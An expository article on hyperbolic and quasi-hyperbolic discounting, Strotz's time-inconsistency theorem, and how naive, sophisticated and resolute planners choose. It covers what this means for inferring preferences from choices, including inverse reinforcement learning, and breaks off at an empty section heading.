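# Hyperbolic discounting, the Strotz model and inferring what people want from what they choose

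## How preferences come to depend on the date of the decision

Hyperbolic discounting means valuing future rewards so that they lose much of their worth over the first days of delay and very little over later ones. A day's wait therefore matters much more between today and tomorrow than between day 30 and day 31. Psychologists and economists use this pattern to explain why people plan to save, study or exercise and then do something else when the time comes. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz showed that someone who discounts the future by its distance from the present, at anything but a constant rate, will generally abandon today's best plan later on, even if nothing unexpected happens.

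When preferences depend on the date of the decision, it is harder to infer what people want from what they choose. An economist may use savings decisions to infer how much people value retirement income, and a programmer may write software that learns a user's tastes from clicks. In both cases, the same person might have chosen differently on another day.

Suppose a person can have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, and today she chooses the $110. Thirty days later, when she can have the $100 immediately or the $110 the next day, she takes the $100. The amounts come from *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a survey of research on choices between costs and benefits at different dates. Economists call it a preference reversal when someone chooses a larger, later reward in advance but switches to a smaller, sooner one when it is immediately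 available.

A simple discount function reproduces it. A discount function is the weight a person gives to a benefit or cost according to how far ahead it lies. Suppose her weight for anything d days away is 1/(1+d), and suppose for simplicity that she spends each payment on arrival and that its value to her is proportional to the amount. The decision date, the date at which she makes the choice, then settles the outcome:

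| Decision date | Value of $100 on day 30 | Value of $110 on day 31 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/31 ≈ 3.23 | 110/32 ≈ 3.44 | $110 |
| Day 21 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 | either |
| Day 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |

On day 0, she gives the later payment about 3% less weight than the earlier one, and the 10% premium more than makes up for that. By day 30, she gives the later payment only half the weight. Her ranking flips on day 21, nine days before the smaller payment is due.

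The weight 1/(1+d) makes $110 tomorrow worth $55 today, and few people would discount that steeply. The weight 1/(1+kd) allows milder discounting through a smaller k. With these two payments, her preference then flips 10 − 1/k days before the $100 is due. If k is 0.2, it flips five days before. If k is below 0.1, it never flips, and she waits for the $110. So hyperbolic discounting can produce reversals, but not for every pair of rewards.

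### What a choice reveals

Revealed preference is the principle that a person's choices show what they prefer. Someone who takes tea when coffee is available at the same price presumably prefers tea, at least at that moment. As choices accumulate, they narrow down a single ranking, which an observer can use to predict the next choice or to judge which outcome would suit the person better.

All of this requires the choices to come from the same ranking. In the example, the options are $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, whichever day she decides. She chooses the $110 when she decides on day 0 and the $100 when she decides on day 30. Unless she is indifferent between them, no single ranking yields both choices.

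One solution is to give her a separate ranking for every decision date. Halevy (2015) does this in *Time Consistency*, using a sequence of complete and transitive rankings of dated payments, one for each date at which the person might choose. ("Transitive" means that if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C.) The rankings describe only her choices, and Halevy points out that many different mental processes could produce the same choices.

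If a person's ranking of the options can depend on the date of the decision, her choices on day 0 are evidence only about her day-0 ranking. Inferring her day-30 ranking from them requires an assumption that links the two, such as a discount function of fixed shape. Being able to predict her choices on both days still wouldn't settle which ranking should count as *her* preference.

### Strotz's result

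Strotz imagined a person with a fixed stock of consumption, K, to spread over the period from date 0 to date T, with no risk or uncertainty. A plan is a path C(t) giving the rate of consumption at each date t. At decision date τ the person ranks plans by the quantity

Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

The function u gives the utility of consumption at date t. The weight λ depends only on the distance between t and the present date τ, with λ(0) = 1. The integral adds up the weighted utilities. As τ advances, the only change in the formula is that the weights shift forward with it.

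The date t also appears inside u because a date can matter for reasons other than how far away it is. In Strotz's example, he might care about drinking champagne next September 26 because that date is a certain distance away, or because it is his birthday. The weight he gives it will change, and probably rise, as the day approaches if distance is the reason, but not if the birthday is. Calendar reasons therefore belong in u and distance in λ. Earlier theories had treated the present date as fixed, which makes discounting by calendar date look the same as discounting by distance.

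Discount weights tied to calendar dates can lead to different choices from weights tied to delays once the decision is made on a later day. Suppose the weights 1/(1+d) are fixed by date, so that day 30 has weight 1/31 and day 31 has weight 1/32 on whatever day the person decides. On day 0 she makes the same choice as the person in the table. On day 30 she still compares 3.23 for the $100 with 3.44 for the $110, so she waits for the $110.

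When will a person who re-examines the plan at later dates stick to it? The argument runs in four steps.

**The plan at date 0.** The best plan spreads consumption so that λ(t) · u_C(t) is the same at every date, where u_C is marginal utility, the gain from a little more consumption. If some date offered a higher weighted gain, she could do better by shifting consumption towards it. This step assumes that scores add up across dates, that consumption can move freely between dates, and that marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

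λ′(t)/λ(t) = −u_C′(t)/u_C(t)

where a prime marks a rate of change over time. Along the best plan, in other words, marginal utility grows at the same proportional rate at which the weight shrinks.

**The plan at a later date τ′.** What she has consumed is gone, and she spreads what remains. The same reasoning gives, for all dates from τ′ on,

λ′(t − τ′)/λ(t − τ′) = −u_C′(t)/u_C(t)

This also assumes that her discount function has kept its shape and only shifted forward in time, and that the decision date affects neither u nor the budget, apart from what she has already used up.

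**The two plans coincide.** If the remainder of the old plan is still the best one, a single path satisfies both equations. Their right-hand sides are then equal, so the left-hand sides must be equal too:

λ′(t)/λ(t) = λ′(t − τ′)/λ(t − τ′)

The weight falls at the same proportional rate at distance t as at the shorter distance t − τ′. Since she may re-examine the plan at any date, this holds for every τ′, so the rate must be constant at all distances. (If she could re-examine it only at date 1, the rate could also rise and fall in a cycle of length 1.) Since λ(0) = 1, a constant proportional rate means that λ(t) = γ^t, which is exponential discounting.

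Conversely, with weights γ^t, moving the decision date forward by Δ multiplies every weight by the same number, γ^(−Δ). This rescales the total Φ without changing the order of the plans. Strotz used this proportionality to extend the result well beyond the simple budget problem. The score u can depend on past or future consumption in any way, and the constraints can be arbitrarily complex, provided that the decision date enters only through the shift in λ and what has already happened.

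Strotz called exponential discounting the "harmony case". In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person would divide consumption between them the same way in either year. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) uses the language of economic trade-offs. Under any non-exponential discount function that depends only on how far away a date is, the rate at which a person would swap consumption at one future date for consumption at another changes merely because time passes.

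The result also holds when time comes in discrete steps and the person chooses between streams of gains and losses. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses it in research on how machines can infer preferences from behaviour. The paper defines a discount function as consistent if the better of two streams remains better when both are delayed by the same number of steps. Only exponential functions meet this definition.

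A gym membership is an example of a plan that fails. Buying the membership has a utility of −1, exercising one step later has a utility of −16, and the benefit a step after that has a utility of 30. With weights 1/(1+t), the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Neither exercising nor going home brings an immediate benefit, so the plan fails because the disutility of exercising is now immediate and no longer discounted.

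### How much rests on a sliding discount function

Economists often shorten the theorem to "only exponential discounting is consistent", which is true when weights depend on distance alone. It's easy to overlook this assumption, which enters in the second step above, where the discount function keeps its shape from one decision date to the next.

Halevy separates the result into three properties. *Stationarity* means that, at a single decision date, the ranking of two payments stays the same if both are delayed by the same amount of time. *Time invariance* means that the person ranks "$100 now or $110 tomorrow" the same way whether asked this month or next. *Time consistency* means that the ranking of two payments with fixed calendar dates stays the same whenever the person decides. Any two of these properties imply the third. The person in the opening example has rankings that are time invariant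 but not stationary, so they cannot be time consistent.

A person can lack stationarity and still be consistent, however, by also giving up time invariance, as the calendar-weight person did. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proves that preferences in any additive model are consistent exactly when the decision date can be factored out of the score for each date of consumption. For discount weights, this means that the weight a person deciding at date t gives to date s must equal σ(s)/σ(t) for some function σ, a formula given by Tyson (2007) in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*. Exponential discounting is the only case in which the weight also depends only on the distance between t and s. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) gives a similar classification for decision-makers whose discount function changes with age, and proves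 that a nearly consistent function leads to only small regret over later changes of plan.

Conversely, preferences can reverse even when the discount function is exponential on every decision date. Frederick and colleagues describe someone who discounts at a constant rate on each date, but at a different rate from one date to the next. Suppose γ is 0.97 per day on day 0 and 0.85 per day on day 30. On day 0 the $110 is worth about 42.8 and the $100 about 40.1, so she prefers the $110. On day 30 the $110 is worth 93.5, so she takes the $100 in hand. The hyperbolic discounter makes the same two choices.

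According to Frederick and colleagues, the studies that found preference reversals in people and pigeons found them among choices made on the same day. For example, the same people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and $100 now to $110 tomorrow. This is evidence against stationarity, but it shows that they would reverse the first choice a month later only if we also assume time invariance. Early researchers mostly assumed it without comment, and nearly all other reasoning about hyperbolic discounting relies on it too. It is a reasonable default, but it could be false of some people.

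### The hyperbolic curve and its simpler cousin

The idea that people discount unevenly is older than Strotz's theorem. HET Website's *Varying Time Preference*, a page on the history of economic thought, quotes the nineteenth-century economists William Stanley Jevons and Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk to that effect. Böhm-Bawerk thought there might be a strong difference between an immediate enjoyment and a delayed one, but little or none between two distant ones. In 1928, Frank Ramsey argued that a person who discounts future utility must do so at a constant rate or else later change the plan. Strotz added a general model and a proof.

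Strotz drew a discount curve that drops fast at first and then levels off, but he did not propose a formula for it. He supposed that most people are born with something like this curve, and that parents and social pressure then teach many of them to act as if they discounted at a constant rate. This was a guess about people in general, which he supported with everyday observations (resolutions that begin "starting next month", cars sold with nothing to pay for two months) rather than measurements.

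Psychologists supplied the measurements. *Specious Reward* (Ainslie, 1975) connected the economists' problem with psychological research on impulsiveness, and highlighted Strotz's observation that preferences change even when people have learned nothing new. This research is usually linked with the hyperbola, which has slightly different versions. Frederick and colleagues credit Ainslie with weighting a reward at delay t by 1/t, and the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur with the now standard 1/(1+kt). Laibson traces 1/t further back, to animal experiments by Chung and Herrnstein in 1961. The standard version has the practical advantage of giving an immediate reward a weight of 1, whereas 1/t has no finite value at zero delay. Its discount rate, the proportional fall in weight per unit of time, is k/(1+kt), which starts at k and falls towards zero as the delay grows.

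Economists mostly use a simpler function, which gives successive periods, starting now, the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The long-run discount factor δ applies to each period of delay, as in exponential discounting. A second factor, β, reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate by the same proportion. Present bias is the extra weight this gives to immediate things, and it is larger the further β is below 1. When β equals 1, the function is exponential.

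Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, introduced these weights to describe how a generation values its own consumption against that of its descendants. The philosopher Jon Elster first applied them to one person's decisions, in 1979. In 1997 the economist David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, put them into a model of household saving and called them "quasi-hyperbolic". He used them because they imitate the main feature of the hyperbola and keep most of the easy algebra of exponential discounting.

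The table compares the three. The exponential and quasi-hyperbolic columns use parameter values from an illustration by Laibson, and the hyperbolic column describes the person in the opening example.

| Delay d | Exponential, 0.97^d | Hyperbolic, 1/(1+d) | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.500 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.333 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.091 | 0.543 |
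| 30 | 0.401 | 0.0323 | 0.444 |
| 31 | 0.389 | 0.0313 | 0.439 |

A person will wait one more day for 10% more money if the later day's weight is at least 1/1.1, or about 0.909, of the earlier day's. In the exponential column each day's weight is 0.97 times the previous day's, so this person waits for the $110 on every decision date. In the hyperbolic column the ratio is 0.5 between today and tomorrow and about 0.97 between days 30 and 31. In the quasi-hyperbolic column it is 0.594 for the first day and 0.99 for every day after that.

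The last two people both reverse their preferences, but at different times. The hyperbolic discounter changes her mind nine days before the $100 is due. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter still prefers the $110 on day 29, valuing it at 64.7 against 59.4 for the $100. He switches only on day 30, when β no longer applies to the $100 but still applies to the $110. An observer who saw only their choices on day 0 and day 30 could not tell the two apart.

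Frederick and colleagues describe a 1981 study in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which correspond to annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Falling rates like these fit the hyperbola and rule out a single exponential. But when Frederick and colleagues plotted estimates from many studies against the length of delay, the decline disappeared once they left out studies with delays of a year or less. That looks more like the quasi-hyperbolic pattern, in which the rate drops early and then stays steady, although the evidence is only suggestive because the studies used different methods and subjects.

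### Impatience, changed tastes and news

Time inconsistency occurs when a person's ranking of the same dated options changes predictably as the decision date moves, without any new information. Several other, more ordinary phenomena resemble it.

Impatience is the easiest to separate from inconsistency. A person who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5 per day values $110 tomorrow at $55, as the hyperbolic discounter does. She takes the $100 on day 30, and on day 0 she also says she will take it. She is extremely impatient but consistent. Strotz acknowledged in a footnote that an inconsistent spender may behave more cautiously than a consistent one who discounts more heavily. A single choice of the smaller, sooner reward is therefore not evidence of inconsistency. Detecting inconsistency takes at least two choices, and the difference between their dates has to affect what the person chooses.

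Tastes can change as well. If a man knows in spring that he will no longer like champagne by September, the change is part of u and his spring plan already allows for it. Drouhin likewise distinguishes tastes that vary with the date of consumption, which leave plans intact if the person foresees the change, from tastes that vary with the date of decision, which disrupt them. A change that nobody could have foreseen also alters the ranking. In Strotz's account, the man drops yesterday's plan without any such surprise, because "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function", and the new function is the old one moved forward in time.

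Some apparent changes of preference arise only because the options are incompletely described. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, imagines someone who likes wine now and then but not on consecutive days. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she would like a glass today. She also knows that she will drink wine in nine days, so she would rather have none in ten. Her preference for wine over no wine flips with the delay, which violates stationarity. But when the tenth day arrives she still wants no wine, as she planned. Schwarz takes the case as an objection to Halevy, who says that his three properties don't require preferences about one day to be independent of what happens on other days. The objection seems right for any real person whose preferences about one day do depend on other days. An observer who records an option only as "wine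 on day 10", leaving out the days around it, will therefore infer preference reversals that did not happen.

The remaining possibility is new information, which is probably the most troublesome in practice because records of real choices seldom include what the person learned between making the plan and acting on it. If the woman's car breaks down on day 29 and the repair costs $100, or if she has come to doubt that the $110 will ever arrive, taking the money on day 30 is a sensible revision of the plan. Drouhin leaves uncertainty out of his model because a fully rational person whose income is subject to shocks changes plans all the time, so a changed plan proves nothing about consistency.

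Strotz distinguished three outcomes for a person whose rankings shift in the way the theorem describes. The person may not notice the inconsistency, or may notice it and adopt either what Strotz called the strategy of precommitment or the strategy of consistent planning. Later economists call people who do not notice the conflict naive and those who foresee it sophisticated. Tyson traces these labels to a 1968 paper by Robert Pollak.

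## Predicting the choices of naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

To infer a preference from a choice, an observer predicts what a person would do if she valued fitness highly and what she would do if she valued it only a little, then looks for the valuation that fits what she did. Researchers who build machines for this task split the prediction into a reward function and a behavioural model. The reward function gives a number for how much she values each outcome, regardless of when it arrives. The behavioural model is an assumed rule that turns the reward function into choices, including how she discounts and how she plans.

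An exponential discounter will follow the plan that is best today, because it will still be best tomorrow. For anyone else, today's best plan can conflict with tomorrow's, so predicting her behaviour requires knowing how she deals with the conflict as well as her discount function.

### Three planning procedures

Skalse and Abate define three procedures, which differ in how the person treats her own later choices.

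A naive planner works out the plan that is best by her current preferences and takes its first step. At the next date she works out the best plan again, with the discount function now starting from that date, and takes the new plan's first step. Each time she expects to carry out the rest of the plan, and she is often wrong.

A sophisticated planner starts from the last decision she will face and works out what she will want to choose when she gets there. She takes that choice as given when she considers the decision before it, and so on back to the present. This is the backward induction that game theorists use to predict the moves of different players, applied to one person at different dates.

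A resolute planner works out the best plan once, at the start, and carries it out whatever she later prefers.

Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners each choose differently in Skalse and Abate's gym example. The utilities are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the later benefit. A hyperbolic discounter values the plan at 1 when she starts, but at the gym door she values exercising at −1 and going home at 0.

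The naive planner buys the membership because she expects to use it, but then goes home instead of exercising. The resolute planner buys it and exercises. The sophisticated planner first predicts what she would do at the gym door, and sees that she would go home. Buying would cost her 1 and bring her nothing, so she doesn't buy. All three have the same reward function and discount function. An observer who mistook the sophisticated planner for an exponential discounter would probably conclude that she doesn't care much about fitness.

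With exponential discounting, all three planners make the same choices, as Skalse and Abate prove for every decision problem in the class they study. If γ is 0.9 per step, the plan is worth 8.9 at the start and exercising is worth 11 at the door, so all three buy the membership and use it.

Even when discounting isn't exponential, naive and sophisticated planners make the same last decision, because there is no later choice to forecast. On day 30, for example, both kinds of hyperbolic discounter choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow. They can differ only in earlier decisions, such as whether to buy the membership.

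Resolute planners are harder to predict in another respect, because an observer has to know when they made their plan as well as what their options are. Suppose someone with weights 1/(1+t) can have a reward of 2 now or a reward of 3 one step later. If she plans now, she compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If she made her plan two steps ago, she compared 2/3 with 3/4 and chose the 3, and she now sticks to that choice. Naive and sophisticated planners take the 2 in both cases.

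Strotz did not think it was rational to keep to an old plan once a better one was available. On this view, someone who behaves like a resolute planner has probably bound herself in advance and can no longer switch plans.

### Four Saturdays

In the gym example, foresight saves the sophisticated planner from wasting money, but O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) show in *Doing It Now or Later* that it can also do harm. They study tasks that a person must do exactly once before a deadline. At each date she can act or wait, but she can't commit to acting on a later date.

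In their first example, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The cinema is showing a mediocre film, then a good one, a great one and finally one with Johnny Depp, and missing them means losing 3, 5, 8 and 13 units of utility respectively. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so only the losses matter. She has quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so a loss today counts in full and a loss on any later Saturday counts half.

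A consistent person, with β = 1, writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the mediocre film. The table shows how the other two reason. Each compares the cost of writing the report now with half the cost of writing it on the date she expects to do so if she waits.

| Saturday | Cost of acting now | Naive planner's expected cost of waiting | Sophisticated planner's expected cost of waiting |
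|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (acts in week 2), so she waits | 2.5 (acts in week 2), so she waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (acts in week 3), so she waits | 6.5 (acts in week 4), so she acts |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (acts in week 4), so she waits | 6.5 (acts in week 4), so she would wait |
| 4 | 13 | no choice left, so she acts | no choice left |

The naive planner puts the report off three times, each time believing that she will write it the next Saturday, and misses the Depp film, the one she most wanted to see. The sophisticated planner knows on the second Saturday that if she puts the report off, she will put it off again on the third and miss the Depp film. She therefore writes it on the second Saturday and misses the good film instead. She puts it off on the first Saturday because she knows that she will write it on the second.

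Her behaviour depends on the whole schedule, including the Saturdays after she has written the report. If the deadline were the third Saturday, she would expect to put the report off on the second, so the discounted cost of waiting on the first would be 8/2 = 4. She would therefore write it on the first. The naive planner would still wait until the deadline.

Suppose the films are a reward. The person has a coupon for one film and can't afford another, and the films on the four Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. The consistent person waits for the Depp film. The naive planner intends to wait for it too, because on the first two Saturdays half of 13, or 6.5, is more than 3 or 5. But on the third Saturday she prefers 8 now to 6.5, so she sees the great film.

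The sophisticated planner foresees that she will give in on the third Saturday and see the great film. On the second Saturday, that film would be worth 4 to her at half weight, so she would choose the good film for 5. She foresees this too, so on the first Saturday she compares 3 for the mediocre film now with 2.5 for the good film later, and goes to the mediocre one. She ends up with the worst of the four films even though she predicts her later choices correctly at every step.

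O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in such tasks a sophisticated planner never acts later than a naive one with the same β. A naive planner never acts before a consistent person when the costs are immediate, and never acts after one when the rewards are immediate. But a sophisticated planner can finish an unpleasant job before a consistent person would. In their example, someone can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper earns a later reward of 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she writes it on either of the other days, but she would miss sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. A consistent person writes on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. With β = 1/2, the sophisticated planner knows on Friday that if she waits, she will put the paper off until Sunday. On Friday, she values writing on Sunday at (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5 and writing that day at 12/2 − 3 = 3, so she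 writes on Friday. An observer who assumed that present-biased people always put off unpleasant work would misread her choice.

A small bias can also produce large differences in behaviour. Suppose β is 0.9 and the cost of a job starts at 1 and rises by 10% a week, with a deadline in week 20. Each week, the naive planner weighs next week's cost at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the cost of doing the job now, so she waits. She does the job in week 20, when it costs about 6.1. The sophisticated planner does it in week 2. If a reward grows by 10% a week instead, the naive planner waits until week 19 to take it and the sophisticated planner takes it in week 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin find more generally that a slight present bias can greatly harm naive people when costs are immediate and sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

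### Strotz's solution and Pollak's correction

The gym and Saturday examples involve a few separate decisions. Strotz's own problem was how to spread a stock of consumption over continuous time, where there is no obvious last decision from which to reason backwards. As Tyson describes it, a naive planner in this setting follows each plan only for an instant before replacing it, so her actual path matches each plan only at the moment she makes it.

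For a person who foresees this, Strotz proposed consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow. He supposed that at each date she can control her consumption for a short interval. Her consumption before and after the interval is given, so she only decides how to spread a fixed amount within it. The best plan makes marginal utility grow within the interval at the same proportional rate at which the discount weight λ falls. As the interval shrinks towards zero, only the rate at zero distance matters, which is −λ′(0). This holds at every date, so marginal utility must grow at the constant rate −λ′(0), and she follows the same path as an exponential discounter with γ = e^λ′(0).

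If Strotz were right, predicting a sophisticated consumer's choices would be very easy, because the only feature of her discount function that would matter is its slope at zero. For the hyperbola 1/(1+kt) that slope is −k, so she would act as if she discounted exponentially with γ = e^(−k). With k = 1 per day, γ is about 0.37 per day. She would behave as if her initial, steepest rate of discounting applied at every delay, although her actual discount function flattens out within days.

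The weak point of Strotz's derivation is that it takes the amount consumed in each interval as fixed and covers only how the person spreads it within the interval. Anyone who decides how much to consume today also decides how much to leave for later. Strotz mentioned in a footnote that the person could instead choose each period's consumption separately, but he thought this theory looked more complex and less fruitful, and he had not finished working on it.

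Robert Pollak took up the problem in *Consistent Planning* (1968). According to Encarnacion's *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, Pollak kept the person's original preferences at each date and had her revise her plan at a finite number of dates. At the last date, she chooses the best path for whatever stock is left. At the date before that, she chooses the best path among those she will stick to at the last date. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date. Pollak then let the number of decision dates grow without limit, assuming that the paths converge to a single path.

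When utility is the logarithm of consumption, this path is the same as the naive planner's. Strotz's solution gives a different path, and Pollak concluded that the solution was wrong. Encarnacion writes that Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

Strotz's solution can differ greatly from Pollak's. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has 30 days to use up her stock and gives utility t days away a weight of 1/(1+t). Under Strotz's solution, she starts by consuming at a rate of 100% of the stock per day and has 37% left after one day. The naive planner, and therefore also Pollak's sophisticated planner, starts at a rate of 1/ln 31, or about 29% per day, and has 75% left after one day.

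Encarnacion was not fully persuaded by Pollak either, and objected that the procedure relies on a kind of commitment because it restricts later choices to certain paths. This objection seems mistaken, because the restriction is the person's forecast of what she will want later, and nothing has to force her to follow it.

With logarithmic utility, a sophisticated planner consumes the same amounts as a naive one. Suppose there are three periods, the stock is 100, β is 1/2 and δ is 1. The naive planner consumes 50 in the first period and plans to consume 25 in each of the other two. In the second period she gives the third only half weight, so she consumes two thirds of what is left, and her actual path is 50, 33.3 and 16.7. The resolute planner keeps to 50, 25 and 25.

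The sophisticated planner knows that she will split whatever she leaves, R, into two thirds and one third. She expects utility of ln(2R/3) + ln(R/3) from it, which is 2 ln R plus a constant. The naive planner expects an equal split, which also gives 2 ln R plus a constant. The constants differ, but they don't affect how much either planner wants to leave. Both consume 50 now and follow the same path.

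*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* credits Donaldson and Selden (1981) with showing that in the logarithmic case an unchanging utility function can account for the common plan. Here, a consistent person who gave the three periods fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 would follow the same plan. So we could not tell from a record of what this person consumed whether she was naive or sophisticated, or even that she was inconsistent.

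### Who saves more

Logarithmic utility is a special case, and one might expect a present-biased person in general to save more once she understands her bias. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, show that it depends on the shape of the utility function. They use the common form u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where a higher θ means that the person is less willing to let her consumption vary between dates. Logarithmic utility corresponds to θ = 1. If θ is above 1, the sophisticated planner saves a larger share of her wealth than the naive one, and if θ is below 1 she saves a smaller share. (In the last two periods the shares are always equal.)

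Their formulas give these amounts for the three-period example:

| θ | Naive planner consumes first | Sophisticated planner consumes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 69.0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 41.4 | 41.1 |

The usual explanation is that foresight has two opposing effects on how much the sophisticated planner saves. She knows that she will later spend too fast, which makes saving less worthwhile but also gives her a reason to save more, because less will be left for the final period. At θ = 1 the two effects cancel out. Groneck and colleagues call this explanation incomplete because it covers only the sophisticated planner, and the discount function also changes what the naive planner does.

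Their proof compares the two directly. Let p be the share of her savings that the naive planner intends to consume in the second period, and q the share that either planner will in fact consume then. The sophisticated planner saves more exactly when

q · (p/q)^θ + (1 − q) · ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^θ > 1

At θ = 1, the left-hand side is p + (1 − p) = 1. Whenever p and q differ, a θ above 1 raises it and a θ below 1 lowers it, by Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average). The discount function affects p and q, and so the size of the gap, but it can't reverse the gap's direction. The same rule applies to people who give extra weight to the future (β above 1).

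The result holds for any finite number of periods, even when investment returns are risky. It fails when people have uncertain earnings or cannot borrow freely, because the share of wealth they consume then depends on how much they have. Most households face at least one of these conditions, so θ alone is not a safe basis for predicting who saves more in practice.

### When foresight gives more than one answer

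Backward induction usually gives a single prediction, but ties can allow more than one. Skalse and Abate give an example in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1+t). A person can take a reward of 1/2 now or go on. If she goes on, she chooses one step later between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after another step.

At that later choice she is indifferent, because 2 × 1/2 = 1. From the start, however, the 2 is worth 2/3 and the 1 is worth 1/2. She should therefore go on if she expects to pick the 2, but if she expects to pick the 1, going on is worth no more than stopping and she may as well stop. Both courses are sophisticated. If the immediate reward for stopping were raised to 0.6, she would strictly prefer to go on when she expected to pick the 2 and to stop when she expected to pick the 1. This can't happen with exponential discounting, because two options that tie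 at a later date also tie when she looks ahead to them.

Economists and computer scientists usually add a rule for breaking ties. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a person who is indifferent acts now. Skalse and Abate assume that she picks each of the tied options equally often. In their example, this makes going on worth 7/12, so she goes on. Either rule gives a unique prediction, but the modeller chooses the rule, and a real person may not follow it.

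Prediction is harder when the problem has no fixed last date. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person can take a small treat worth 1, after which she will almost certainly face the same choice again two steps later, or she can begin a long wait for a reward of 100. Beginning the wait is worth 100/30, or about 3.3. If she expects to take the treat every time, doing so is worth about 3.0, so she would rather begin the wait. But if she expects to begin the wait next time, taking one treat first is worth about 4.1, so she would rather put it off. She therefore wouldn't follow either "always take the treat" or "always begin the wait" if she expected to follow it. A sophisticated planner would have to choose at random or vary her choice from one occasion to the next.

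### Partial naivety

Full naivety and full sophistication are both extreme assumptions. O'Donoghue and Rabin also mention people who know they will be present-biased later but underestimate by how much. They suspect that most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive, because people pay to restrict their own later choices, which suggests foresight, yet keep predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow that they lacked today. Tyson complains that applied economists nevertheless made sophistication their standard assumption without much argument about whether it suited the problem.

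Modelling a partially naive planner requires one more parameter, β̂, which is the β she expects to have later. β̂ equals β for a sophisticated planner, equals 1 for a naive one, and lies between the two for a partially naive one. To predict her choice at a given date, the observer uses β̂ to work out by backward induction what she expects to do later, and then uses her true β to work out what she does now. The observer repeats the calculation at the next date, because the planner may not do what she expected.

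On the four Saturdays, a fairly small overestimate of her own β makes her behave like a fully naive planner. Her true β is 1/2. If β̂ is below 8/13, or about 0.615, she correctly expects that she would put the report off on the third Saturday, so she writes it on the second, as a sophisticated planner would. If β̂ is 5/8 (0.625) or more, she expects on the second Saturday that she will write it on the third, so she waits. She then waits again on the third and misses the Depp film. If β̂ is between these two values, she writes the report on the first Saturday, because she expects to skip the second and would rather miss a film worth 3 now than one worth 8 later.

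With the coupon, her choice again changes at 8/13. At or below that value she sees the mediocre film in the first week. Above it she waits until the third week, as a fully naive planner does, so here her overconfidence gets her a better film.

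## Deciding which preference to infer

To predict whether the woman in the gym example will exercise, an observer needs to know her reward function, her discount function and how she plans. An observer who wants to advise her, or to build software that acts for her, must also decide which of her rankings to serve. She values joining and exercising at +1 when she buys the membership, but she values exercising at −1 when she is at the gym door. Without discounting, the plan would be worth −1 − 16 + 30 = +13.

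Even a hundred more observations would only confirm that she prefers exercise when she chooses in advance and home when she chooses at the door, not which preference to act on. The observer also has to decide which preference to infer before collecting data, because different preferences require different data. Her choices at the door show her ranking there, but only early choices that she can't undo show her advance ranking. Some of the criteria below require choices between sets of options, or her own considered opinion.

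### Strotz's doubt

Economists have traditionally relied on consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own preferences should decide what they get. Strotz concluded that the principle "has no meaning" for someone whose preferences change with the date, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals" with competing interests. He gave the example of a man who sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it. The principle doesn't settle whether the man's earlier or later preference should count.

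Strotz compared such a person to a family of brothers who share an estate. Each brother cares about all of them, but not equally. The oldest divides each year's proceeds, and everyone knows that the oldest will die each year. Each new head of the family has different favourites from the last. The present head can tie the money up in a trust, or give his favourites extra now, knowing they will be out of favour later. An outsider who wanted to respect the family's preference would find only the preferences of its successive heads.

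Strotz still suggested letting people bind themselves, provided that the commitment began a couple of years later. He thought people could probably allocate resources among future dates as well as the state could do it for them, as long as none of the dates was near. Writing in the 1950s, he considered Mr Smith as good a judge as anybody of the relative importance of the Mr Smith of 1960 and the Mr Smith of 1970. He worried instead about decisions that bring pleasure now but make people worse off later, and he suspected that the ethical questions they raise have no answer.

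### The moment of choice and the long run

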